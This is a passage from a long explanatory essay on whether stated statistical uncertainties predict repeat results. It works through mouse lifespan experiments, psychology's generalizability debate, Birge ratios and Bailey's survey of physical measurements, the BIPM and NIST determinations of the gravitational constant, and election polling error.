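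| Does the drug change lifespan, on average? | Variation of the effect between sites | 2.5 | 0.254 |

Differences in average lifespan between sites cancel out when treated mice are compared with untreated mice at the same site. The last two rows show tests of the same average effect that lead to opposite conclusions.

If we assume for simplicity that each of the six combinations of site and treatment had 73 mice, the average gain in lifespan is about 70 days. The variation between mice gives this gain a standard error of 23 days, which puts it 3.1 standard errors from zero (the square of 3.1 gives the *F* of 9.4, allowing for rounding). The differences between the three site effects give a standard error of 44 days, which puts the gain only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The smaller standard error estimates how much the average gain would vary with new mice at the same three sites, and the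 larger one estimates how much it would vary with three new sites of the same kind. The drug's average effect can therefore be well established at these sites but uncertain elsewhere.

The second test has little power because it uses only three effects. With so few, the standard error is estimated so roughly that the average must be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the usual 1.96. If the true gain averages 70 days and varies between sites as much as this experiment suggests, an experiment with three sites would find a significant effect about 16% of the time. Unlimited mice at each site would raise this only to about 20%, whereas 12 sites of the original size would raise it to about 80%. Lazic calls the test asymmetric because a significant result is strong evidence for the drug but a nonsignificant one is hardly evidence against it.

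The three sites are also too few to estimate precisely how much the effect varies. After subtracting variation between mice, the standard deviation of the effect between sites is about 65 days, but its 95% interval runs from almost zero to nearly 480. If 65 days is right and the effects are normally distributed, the drug would shorten life at about one new site in seven, much as Yates saw with manure. Lazic takes the significant difference between sites to show that the effect is not reproducible across them. A nonsignificant difference would not reliably show that the effect is reproducible, because with so few sites it is compatible with large variation.

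### Fixed or random?

Lazic runs both tests but prefers to treat batches as *fixed*, which limits the conclusion to the batches in the experiment. Three to five batches are too few to estimate the variance between them well, and treating them as fixed avoids assuming that their effects are normally distributed. Lazic also wants to know only whether the results were stable within this experiment. The alternative is to treat batches as *random* factors, in Machery's sense, and include their variation in the standard error. This is harder to do well, but it suits a claim about what a drug does in mice, which extends beyond the three sites tested.

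Psychologists have debated the same choice for decades. In 1973 Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test a handful of words and draw conclusions about language as if they had tested every word. According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman had raised the problem in 1964, and it applies equally to faces, voices, pictures and logic problems.

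Suppose the 20 words in the memory experiment with 200 students are ten nouns and ten verbs. In the language as a whole, nouns and verbs are equally memorable, with an average recall rate of 50%, but the rates for individual words vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference in average recall between the ten nouns and the ten verbs will then vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A standard error based on the students alone is only about 1.5 points, so about 52% of such experiments find a significant difference that doesn't exist in the language as a whole. With 2,000 students, the figure rises to about 83%.

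Forster and Dickinson's simulations, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, show that the 52% is not peculiar to the example. In extreme cases, false positives can be at least ten times as common as the researcher intends. To correct for this, Clark proposed running the test once with participants as the units (*F*₁) and once with words (*F*₂), then combining the results as min *F*′ = *F*₁*F*₂/(*F*₁ + *F*₂), which is always smaller than either. In an experiment that Schuurman (2011) discusses, an effect was significant over participants and nearly so over words, but min *F*′ gave a *p*-value of 0.195.

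The remedy can be too strict. Forster and Dickinson found it very conservative when words differ little. Schuurman also summarises a reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that researchers seldom pick words at random. If researchers match the words carefully, or rotate them so that each word appears in every condition, most of the differences between words cancel and the test over participants is enough. Rotation works for comparing loud and quiet presentation, for example, but not for comparing nouns and verbs, because a noun can't appear in the verb condition.

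Analysts can now include participants and stimuli as two random factors in one model. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2025 tutorial, explains when the second factor matters by distinguishing repeated measurements of the same experience from stimuli that stand for others of their kind. In brain imaging, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that standardized effects became much smaller once the model treated stimuli as random, probably because the experiments used few stimuli, though they had relatively many participants.

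### Splitting the error into components

In educational testing, Lee Cronbach and his colleagues had developed a more general approach, *generalizability theory*, which gives each source of error its own term, whereas classical test theory divides a score into a true value and a single error. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, asked how well one can infer a person's "universe score" from a set of observations. The universe score is the person's average over all the observations that the tester would have accepted instead.

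Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses the example of a writing test in which people respond to several essay prompts and several raters mark every essay. The variance of the scores has seven components. Three come from the people, the prompts and the raters. Another three come from their pairwise combinations (some people do better on certain prompts, some raters favor certain people, and some raters mark certain prompts harshly). The seventh contains the three-way combination and all remaining error. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes a study of such a test with 100 people, four prompts and two raters.

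Suppose the estimated variances are 0.15 for people's strengths on particular prompts, 0.04 for raters' leanings toward particular people and 0.12 for the remainder. The other sources of error affect everybody equally, so they don't matter when comparing people. With four prompts and two raters, the error variance of a person's average score is 0.15/4 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/8, or 0.0725. Doubling the number of raters would reduce it to 0.055, while doubling the number of prompts would reduce it further, to about 0.046.

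The prompts are "fixed" if the testers care only about these four. A person's strength on them is then part of what the test measures rather than error, so the error variance drops to 0.035 and the standard error drops from 0.27 to 0.19, even though the data are the same.

### Does psychology leave most components out?

In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued that many uncertainty intervals in psychology are too narrow for the claims they are used to support. Psychologists make claims about broad classes of people, stimuli, tasks and settings, but their models usually include random variation only between participants, and sometimes between stimuli. Leaving out a source of variation amounts to assuming that its variance is zero. Using many sites doesn't solve this if they all use the same material. In one of Yarkoni's examples, many laboratories repeated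 a memory experiment, all with the same video of a robbery. He urged psychologists either to vary more of these conditions and model the variation, or to make narrower claims.

*Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes Epstein, who wrote during social psychology's earlier crisis that even a replicable result would probably not hold if the stimuli changed slightly.

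*There is no generalizability crisis*, one of the 38 commentaries the journal published on Yarkoni's article, rejects his diagnosis because nobody can define the full universe of ways to measure a psychological concept, and because such a concept is more than the sum of its measurements. It argues that psychologists already have sound ways to evaluate generality, such as trying to falsify or confirm a theory. The lack of a defined universe is a serious obstacle to Yarkoni's remedy, since a variance component is meaningful only relative to some population of tasks or stimuli. But it doesn't justify the narrow intervals, because a standard error based on participants still doesn't measure how the result would differ with another task.

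Visser, Sullivan and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis and consider many of the problems worse in infant research. They recommend addressing them through ManyBabies, a large collaboration of infant laboratories. A single project can also test a wider range of conditions. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* describes a study in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas that also varied the instructions and the type of material, and tested whether the site affected the results. When planning the study, the researchers reasoned that if similar effects appeared under all these conditions, they would hold in the wider population. The mouse experiment suggests more caution, because a study at three sites can reveal a large difference between sites but can't rule one out.

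### Leaving out a whole trial

A prediction model's performance on new patients from the same study can be compared directly with its performance on patients from another study. In ordinary cross-validation, the analyst holds back patients at random, so the test patients share a protocol, a period and usually a set of clinics with the patients used to train the model. Holding back an entire site or trial removes some of these shared conditions.

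Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues did this with five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024). They had data on 1,513 patients from the trials, which had recruited at 194 sites on four continents. Their models used 217 predictors, such as symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and treatment, to predict whether a patient would meet the criteria for remission after four weeks. They measured success by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the proportions of remitting and non-remitting patients that a model classifies correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

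| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients who trained the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The models' apparent advantage over chance fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when they had to predict new patients from the same trial. This drop was due to overfitting, which ordinary cross-validation detects. The advantage fell further, to 0.04, when they had to predict patients from a different trial, and cross-validation within a trial did not detect this second drop. Training on four trials at once didn't help. Chekroud and colleagues found the same pattern with other definitions of improvement and with a different type of model.

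They suggest three explanations. The trials enrolled different kinds of patients, including teenagers, older adults and people in their first episode of illness. The data may also have lacked important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Finally, outcomes may depend on features of a trial, such as its recruitment and treatment procedures. A feature that is the same for every patient in a trial can't be a predictor in a model trained on that trial, just as you can't detect a thermometer's offset from 100 of its own readings. The first explanation is probably not enough, because models transferred poorly even between the most similar trials.

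The result concerns one disorder and a prediction task that was hard even within a trial. Still, most studies of such models test them only on internal samples. Chekroud said in PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) that, because they were new, models built from small samples had generated more enthusiasm than they deserved.

### When the same team repeats its own finding

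Many psychology papers report an effect in two or more separate studies. This looks like stronger evidence than batches or sites, because each study has new participants and often a new design. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, tested whether it is. He used data from the Open Science Collaboration, whose members had repeated 100 published psychology studies, and compared effects that the original paper had shown more than once with effects that it had shown only once. The table gives the number that were significant in the independent repeat:

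| Field | Repeated in the original paper | Not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Social psychology | 5 of 29 | 8 of 25 |
| Cognitive psychology | 7 of 13 | 14 of 29 |
| Both | 12 of 42 (29%) | 22 of 54 (41%) |

The data were 8.72 times as probable if the team's own repeats made no difference to the chance of success as if they improved it. Effects, expressed as correlations, shrank by 0.20 on average whether or not the team had repeated them. However, the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the odds of success of repeated effects runs from about a quarter to 1.4 times those of unrepeated ones, so a modest benefit remains possible. For cognitive psychology alone, the evidence is inconclusive.

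Kunert favors selective reporting and related practices as the explanation for failed replications. He also considers whether effects depend on unknown features of the context, such as the time of day. The original teams had mostly varied their designs on purpose when they repeated their own studies, while the independent teams copied the original procedure as closely as they could. If context were the cause, effects that survived the larger changes should also survive the smaller ones, so the effects that the original teams had repeated should have replicated more often than the others, but they didn't. In surveys that Kunert cites, 42% to 50% of psychologists admitted having at least once reported only the studies that "worked". Many also admitted checking their results during data collection and stopping once they were significant, which can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to between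 22% and 29%.

These practices make successful repeats easy to produce. Suppose an effect doesn't exist, but flexible stopping gives each study a 25% chance of a significant result that the team can present as support. If the team runs four studies and publishes only the successes, it will have at least two successes to publish about 26% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 5% per study, the figure would be 1.4%.

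Kunert's argument against the context explanation is weaker than his case that the repeats had little predictive value. A team that changes its design usually keeps the same laboratory, participant pool and way of treating participants. An effect that depends on any of these would appear in all of the team's studies but not elsewhere, even if the team reported everything. Comparing success rates can't distinguish such dependence on context from selective reporting.

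Repeat studies by the same team with the same protocol can't show how much the effect varies between teams or protocols. Only a study with another team or protocol can reveal that variation. A shared incentive to publish successes also biases the average effect and makes the published repeats agree too well, because those that disagreed were left unpublished. Researchers can prevent this without a second laboratory by fixing the number of batches or studies in advance and reporting the effect in every one.

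## How well do stated uncertainties predict the next physical measurement?

Physicists have measured some quantities dozens of times, in different laboratories and with different instruments, and almost always state an uncertainty, so anyone can check whether later results fall as close to earlier ones as those uncertainties imply. In 1961 W. J. Youden, a statistician at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), complained that laboratories' results differed by many times their own error estimates. He later listed 15 estimates of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, published between 1895 and 1961. Each new value lay outside the limits the previous author had stated.

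### What a physicist's uncertainty includes

A physicist's stated uncertainty usually covers more than the scatter of the readings. The *statistical* part reflects that scatter and shrinks as more readings are taken. The *systematic* part allows for errors that all the readings may share, such as a miscalibrated instrument or an imperfect correction for temperature, so taking more readings doesn't reduce it. Researchers estimate it from calibration data, theory or judgement. They usually publish a single figure, the square root of the sum of the two squared parts.

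The melting-point laboratory in case C could correct its intervals this way. If the staff know from the manufacturer's certificate that the thermometer may be wrong by 0.5 degrees, they can state an uncertainty of 0.51 degrees instead of 0.1, and their 95% intervals will contain the true melting point about 95% of the time. If they wrongly believe the thermometer is good to 0.2 degrees, they will state 0.22, and the intervals will contain the true melting point only about 61% of the time.

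Physicists can't allow for an error they haven't thought of. Bailey (2018), in *Not Normal*, gives an example from the Large Electron Positron collider, where physicists measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson. For the first five years, they didn't know that nearby trains affected the results. Current leaking from the electric railway flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and changed the magnetic field.

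### The Birge ratio

In 1932 the physicist Raymond Birge described a simple way to compare stated uncertainties with the actual scatter. Suppose three laboratories measure the same compound:

| Laboratory | Result | Stated uncertainty | Weight | Distance from weighted mean | The same, in stated uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 0.1 | 100 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 0.2 | 25 | +0.2 | +1 |
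| 3 | 80.8 | 0.2 | 25 | +0.6 | +3 |

Each weight is 1 divided by the squared uncertainty, so precise results count for more. The weighted mean is 80.2. If the stated uncertainties are right, its own uncertainty is 1/√150, or 0.08, because the weights add up to 150. Birge called this figure the *internal consistency*. (It concerns the stated uncertainties of several measurements, and is not the same as Liu and Meng's internal consistency check on one dataset.)

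The *external consistency* uses the actual scatter. The squares of the numbers in the last column add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. With correct uncertainties, the sum would be 2 on average, one less than the number of laboratories. The results therefore vary √(14/2), or 2.6, times as much as the stated uncertainties imply. This factor is the *Birge ratio*, and multiplying 0.08 by it gives an external consistency of 0.22.

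With so few laboratories, the ratio can be well above 1 by chance. If the uncertainties are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, the ratio has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.7 with three results, and the same chance of exceeding 1.3 with sixteen. The chance of a ratio as high as 2.6 from three laboratories is about 1 in 1,100.

A ratio near 1 does not rule out an error shared by the laboratories. For example, in 1941 Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The measurements from that period agreed well with one another, but the accepted value is now 299,792, which differs from Birge's by about four times his stated margin.

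In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later, more accurate ones, and found that physicists had consistently understated their uncertainty. They connected this to psychological research on overconfidence, in which people asked for a range that almost certainly contains an unknown quantity tend to give one that is too narrow.

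### What happened in 41,000 measurements

Bailey carried out a much larger comparison, of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. Bailey took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties. Laboratories 1 and 3 in the example above differ by 0.8 degrees and have a combined uncertainty of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22, so z is 3.6. If uncertainties are accurate and errors are normal, z should exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and exceed 5 in about 6 of every 10 million pairs.

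| Type of measurement | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | Value of z that 95% of pairs stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory tests | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

If a measurement is repeated exactly, the second estimate falls inside the first 95% interval 83% of the time, which corresponds to a z below 1.39 when the two uncertainties are equal. Interpolating between Bailey's figures gives a rate of roughly 70% for particle physics and medicine, and only about half for interlaboratory tests. So an interval from particle physics is a fair guide to where most other results will fall, but a very poor guide to how far away the worst ones will be.

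The medical figures are a narrower test than the physical ones. Most of them compare proportions of patients, such as death rates with a drug and with a placebo, and Bailey calculated their uncertainties from the numbers of patients alone, so these uncertainties don't account for differences between trials. The medical uncertainties still do about as well as those in particle physics, probably because the sampling error in a typical group of 100 patients is large enough to hide moderate differences between trials.

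Selective publication is unlikely to explain the large disagreements by itself. Researchers and journals may prefer striking results, which are more likely to be wrong, but selection can only pick from the errors that occur. If errors were normally distributed, a laboratory would have to discard well over a million results for each pair with a z above 5.

The interlaboratory tests provide more direct evidence. An organizer might divide an archaeological sample among many laboratories, ask each to date it, and collect all the results. None of the laboratories knows the expected answer or what the others have found. Nobody can steer a result toward the expected value or leave out an awkward one, yet large disagreements are most common in these tests. Selective publication may still add to the problem in other fields, but it can't be the whole cause.

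Some of the disagreements are mistakes. In the largest, a laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 becquerels per kilogram, plus or minus 0.82, when the true value was about 31. The interlaboratory tests also include routine work by commercial laboratories. But even when national laboratories compare measurement standards, which should represent the best available practice, 6.2% of pairs have a z above 5.

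Physicists' expectations may even hide some of the disagreement between measurements. Bailey found that two measurements of the same quantity are more likely to agree if they were published at about the same time. The physicists may have used the same methods, or looked harder for errors when their results differed from recent ones. In either case, the agreement makes the measurements look more accurate than they are.

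### Why a few results are very wrong

Bailey found that the values of z follow curves with a center of about the right width but very heavy tails. If every laboratory understated its uncertainty by the same factor, z would follow a wider normal curve, and very large values would still be rare. Doubling all the uncertainties in particle physics would halve every z, but about 0.4% of pairs would still exceed 5, which is 7,000 times the rate for a normal distribution.

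The observed tails probably result from how researchers look for hidden errors. They repeat a measurement at different times, with different instruments or under different conditions, and investigate if the results disagree too much. These checks usually reveal a large error, and the team then corrects it or increases the stated uncertainty. The checks miss a large error only by chance or when it is the same under all the conditions. Bailey shows that this process can produce the observed tails if the number of truly independent checks is small. Under one common assumption about the sizes of hidden errors, two or three such checks would explain most of the data. This explanation is hard to test because few teams publish their checks in full.

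Stated uncertainties predict the next measurement much better for some groups of measurements. For particles classed as stable, whose properties are usually easier to measure, only 0.7% of pairs have a z above 5, and 95% have one below 2.5. A repeat would fall inside the first 95% interval about 80% of the time, close to the benchmark of 83%. Measurements since 2000 have even lighter tails. More than a third of these come from two very similar experiments, BaBar and Belle, which might have made the agreement look better than it is, but Bailey found no significant difference between their measurements and the rest.

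The number of measurements and the importance of the quantity don't seem to explain this success. Quantities with ten or more measurements have tails about as heavy as the others. The fundamental constants, which physicists consider especially important, have a z above 5 in 7.8% of pairs, more than ten times the rate for stable particles. Sharing methods and comparing results regularly may matter more. Six leading national laboratories work this way, and their comparisons of physical standards such as length and mass have the lightest tails in the study. But their chemical measurements, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, have tails as heavy as those in nuclear physics.

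### The gravitational constant

Newton's gravitational constant, or *G*, determines how strongly two masses attract each other. It is hard to measure because the attraction between objects small enough to fit in a laboratory is extremely weak. (All values of *G* below are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².)

CODATA, a committee that recommends values for physical constants, relies on sixteen determinations of *G*. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculated their scatter, allowing for equipment shared by some of them. The sum of squares is 196 but should be about 15, so the Birge ratio is √(196/15), or 3.6. In a 2017 review, Rothleitner and Schlamminger put the ratio at about five for the determinations available then.

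CODATA multiplies all the stated uncertainties by 3.9, the factor needed to bring every determination within two expanded uncertainties of the recommended value. The most extreme result therefore determines the factor, which is close to the Birge ratio but chosen differently. The recommended value is 6.67430 with an uncertainty of 0.00015.

One of the highest values came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. Its physicists used a torsion balance, in which small masses hang from a thin metal strip and larger masses around them pull them sideways. In free mode, the strip twisted and the team measured the angle. In servo mode, an electric force held the balance still, and the team calculated the gravitational pull from the voltage required.

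In 2001, the BIPM team measured the gravitational constant as 6.67553 in servo mode and 6.67565 in free mode (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²), for a combined value of 6.67559 ± 0.00027, according to the review *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant*. The team then rebuilt and replaced most of the apparatus, and in 2013 it got 6.67554 ± 0.00016. The agreement between two methods and two versions of the balance gave the team good reason to trust its result, but the values were significantly higher than those of other researchers, as *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance* notes.

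In 2016 the BIPM sent the balance to NIST, where Stephan Schlamminger and his colleagues repeated the experiment. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first replication of a high-precision measurement of *G*. According to Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*, the team kept the basic design and procedure but replaced the disk that holds the small masses, rewrote the control software and used sapphire masses as well as copper ones.

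Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer the result toward the French value. According to NIST, a colleague therefore subtracted a secret number from some of the measured masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but then realized he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024, and the team spent almost two more years on the analysis.

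The new value is 6.67387, which NIST puts at 0.0235% below the BIPM's. (The BIPM's published value of 6.67554 makes the difference 0.025%.) Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the new value's uncertainty as 0.00038, which puts it about four combined uncertainties below the BIPM's. If both uncertainties were right and the errors were normally distributed, a difference that large would have a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. The abstract in NIST's publication record instead gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020, which would increase the difference to about seven combined uncertainties. The 6.67387 figure is only about one combined uncertainty below CODATA's recommended value.

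The agreement between the BIPM's measurements therefore poorly predicted what another team would find, even with the same balance. Something that stayed the same in both BIPM experiments, or that changed when the balance moved to NIST, shifted the result by far more than the stated uncertainties allow.

The NIST team found one possible contributor to the gap. A small temperature difference inside the vacuum chamber can make the remaining gas twist the balance slightly. Schlamminger said in The Debrief's *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade* that nobody had described this effect before and that the BIPM's uncertainty did not allow for it. He couldn't say how large it had been in France, because he knew little about the temperature and pressure there, but he thought it unlikely to explain the whole gap. The effect produced a torque of about 1.4 piconewton metres at NIST, and the gravitational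 torque in the French experiment was about 31,500 piconewton metres, so an effect of the same size would have changed the French value by about 44 parts per million, less than a fifth of the gap.

Experts doubt that an unknown law of physics explains why measurements of *G* disagree. Ian Robinson of Britain's National Physical Laboratory told CNN that small, undiscovered effects in some of the experiments were much more likely (Hunt, in *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G*).

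### NIST's own four results

The NIST value combines four results, one for each kind of mass in each mode:

| Masses and mode | Value of *G* | Stated uncertainty, parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, servo | 6.67364 | 23 |
| Copper, free | 6.67402 | 30 |
| Sapphire, servo | 6.67264 | 38 |
| Sapphire, free | 6.67364 | 94 |

In servo mode, the sapphire value is 150 parts per million lower than the copper one, although NIST's announcement described the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical. Kumar analysed the four results in October 2026, allowing for the errors they share, and found that they scatter 2.9 times as much as their stated uncertainties imply. So the excess variation appears even within one laboratory when the team changes the masses and the mode.

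The published uncertainty already reflects some of this. Combining results normally reduces the uncertainty, but the published value of 57 parts per million is more than twice that of the copper servo result alone. The increase probably comes from the NIST team's model, which allows for a separate unexplained effect in each of the four configurations.

The pattern of disagreement also gives a clue to its cause. In all four matched comparisons between the modes (three with copper masses and one with sapphire), the torque was higher in free mode, by 1.4 to 2.1 piconewton metres. Kumar found that a constant torque of 1.9 piconewton metres added by one mode fits these differences much better than a change of the same percentage in every torque. The misfit is 1.1 for the constant torque and 12.1 for the percentage change, where about 3 is expected by chance. The constant torque would shift *G*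 by 61 parts per million for copper but by 137 for sapphire, because sapphire is less dense and produces a weaker signal.

This torque is similar in size to the one NIST traced to temperature differences, but Kumar stresses that the similarity doesn't establish the cause. The data can't show which mode is wrong. A further experiment could vary the distance between the masses. If the extra torque is constant, the percentage error in *G* should grow as the gravitational signal weakens, whereas an error proportional to the signal should stay the same in percentage terms.

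### Scaling the uncertainties or adding a term

Chemists and metrologists call this excess variation *dark uncertainty*. It doesn't appear in any laboratory's list of error sources, but it must exist because the results scatter more than the listed sources can explain. Bailey cites an analysis by Thompson and Ellison of 28 comparisons among national laboratories in chemical analysis. In six of them, the results varied more than five times as much as expected.

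Once analysts know that dark uncertainty is present, they can include it in two ways. CODATA multiplies every stated uncertainty by a common factor. Others add the same extra variance to each result, which amounts to estimating the variation between studies (the b_j in the earlier equation). For the three laboratories in the Birge example, the scatter matches expectations with either a factor of 2.6 or an extra standard deviation of 0.37 degrees.

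| | As stated | Common factor | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of laboratory 1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Uncertainty of laboratories 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Share of the weight given to laboratory 1 | 67% | 67% | 38% |
| Combined result | 80.20 ± 0.08 | 80.20 ± 0.22 | 80.37 ± 0.23 |
| Expected difference between this and a new result with a stated uncertainty of 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

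The two methods give almost the same uncertainty for the combined result, but their values differ by 0.17 degrees. Multiplying every uncertainty by a common factor keeps the original weights, so laboratory 1 counts four times as much as each of the others. Adding the same variance to every laboratory makes the weights more equal, because the added term is large compared with the difference between uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2.

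The last row shows an even greater difference. Suppose a new laboratory claims an uncertainty of 0.01 degrees. An analyst who applies a common factor increases this to 0.026 degrees and still expects the new result to be very accurate. An analyst who adds variance assumes that the new laboratory has an unknown offset as large as everyone else's, however precise its readings are.

Which method is right depends on how hidden errors relate to stated ones. In case C, taking more readings doesn't shrink the laboratories' offsets, so the factor needed would grow with the number of readings, while an added standard deviation of 0.5 would always be right. A common factor makes more sense if careful laboratories reduce their hidden errors along with their known ones. Bailey reports that the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys held a similar view, that the systematic part of the error depends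 on the size of the random part.

The evidence is mixed. Kumar compared two corrections on the sixteen determinations of *G*, using a standard score for how well a model fits. Multiplying the stated uncertainties by a common factor did better than adding a term to them, with a relative weight of 0.58 against 0.10. When Kumar allowed both corrections at once, the added term was effectively zero. But a ratio of about six to one from only sixteen results is modest evidence, and Kumar doesn't take it as proof that the hidden errors are proportional to the stated uncertainties.

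Bailey's data on the lifetimes of radioactive nuclei, by contrast, point to an added term rather than a common factor. The core of the distribution of z was nearly twice as wide as it should be for measurements with a stated uncertainty of less than 0.5% of the value, but about right for less precise measurements. A common factor would affect both groups equally, whereas an added term would most affect the measurements with the smallest stated uncertainties.

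Kumar used the NIST experiment to test a correction on new data. Kumar estimated the common factor to be 3.0 from the earlier determinations, leaving out the BIPM's second result because NIST had used the same balance. With the uncertainties as stated, the four NIST results had a probability of about 1 in 80 million, given the earlier determinations. After Kumar multiplied all the uncertainties by 3.0, including NIST's own, the probability was 38%.

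That success depends on applying the factor to NIST as well. When Kumar increased only the uncertainty of the earlier average and left NIST's stated uncertainties unchanged, the probability was still only about 1 in 4 million. Most of the remaining misfit, about 25 of 36 units, came from disagreement among NIST's four results, which no correction to the older measurements could remove. Anyone predicting the next measurement of *G* therefore has to decide how far to trust an uncertainty that the next team hasn't yet published. If the past pattern continues, Kumar expects that team's result to differ from the historical average by about three times its stated uncertainty.

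## Do polls and behavioural experiments repeat within their margins of error?

Pollsters learn the true vote share after an election, so they can compare a poll's stated margin of error with its actual error. Behavioural experiments, like measurements of *G*, have no known true value to check against, so researchers can only compare one study with another.

### Polls against election results

A poll's *margin of error* is normally half the width of a 95% interval, calculated as if the respondents were a simple random sample of voters. With 800 respondents, it is about 3.5 percentage points. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level US elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They measured each poll's error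 as the difference between the Republican share of the two-party vote in the poll and in the result. The root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 3.5 points, nearly twice the 1.8 or so that a 3.5-point margin of error implies.

| Office | Root mean square error, points | Expected from random sampling | 95% intervals that contained the result | Average size of the error shared by polls of one race |
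|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Random sampling is only one source of error. More than 90% of the people pollsters try to reach don't respond, and those who do may vote differently from the rest. Pollsters also have to guess which respondents will vote. Opinions can change before election day, but this explains little of the error, since polls taken a month before the election were about as accurate as those taken a week before.

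All the polls of a race share some error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues showed this by simulating unbiased polls with twice the variance of random samples. The averages of these simulated polls were still closer to the election results than the averages of the real polls, especially in races for senator and governor. The likely reason is that pollsters miss the same people and make similar assumptions about turnout, so an unexpected turnout shifts their errors in the same direction. Over all the elections, the polls favored neither party. In the earlier equation, the shared error is an offset *b* that is the same for every pollster covering a given election.

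Averaging polls doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose this shared error varies between races with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and each poll adds an independent error of the same typical size. The typical total error is then √(2.6² + 2.6²), or 3.7 points, as in the Senate races. But each pollster assumes a random sample with a standard error of 2.0 points.

| Polls averaged | Standard error for independent random samples | Actual typical error | 95% intervals that contain the result |
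|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 12% |

A second average of ten polls of the same race would fall inside the first one's interval about 71% of the time, but the election result would fall inside it only 35% of the time. The two averages agree more often because they share an error that cancels when we compare them. Polls can therefore reproduce one another fairly well while all of them are wrong. If the shared error stays constant, it also cancels when we compare polls over time, so polls track changes in a candidate's support better than they measure its level.

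The shared errors were also correlated between races, at 0.39 to 0.50 for different offices in the same state. The day before the 2016 presidential election, the *New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning. Donald Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but in nearly all the key swing states.

*Bias and excess variance in election polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2024) extended the analysis to presidential elections up to 2020 and Senate elections from 1992 to 2020. Its model let voters' preferences drift from day to day, to avoid counting real changes of opinion as polling error. Compared with earlier methods, its estimates of the shared error were about 10% less extreme for presidential races and 25% less extreme for Senate races, and it found much less excess scatter between polls. But the polls still overstated support for the Democrats by about 2 points in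 both the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

Doubling every margin would not reliably correct for all this. In a 2026 discussion of the original analysis on a statistics blog, *Survey Statistics*, a reader objected that bias doesn't usually depend on sample size, and Gelman, who had co-written the analysis, agreed that the factor of two is not a general rule. A poll of 10,000 people has a margin of about 1 point. Doubling it gives 2 points, which is still too small when the shared error alone averages 2 points.

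### When does an experiment count as repeated?

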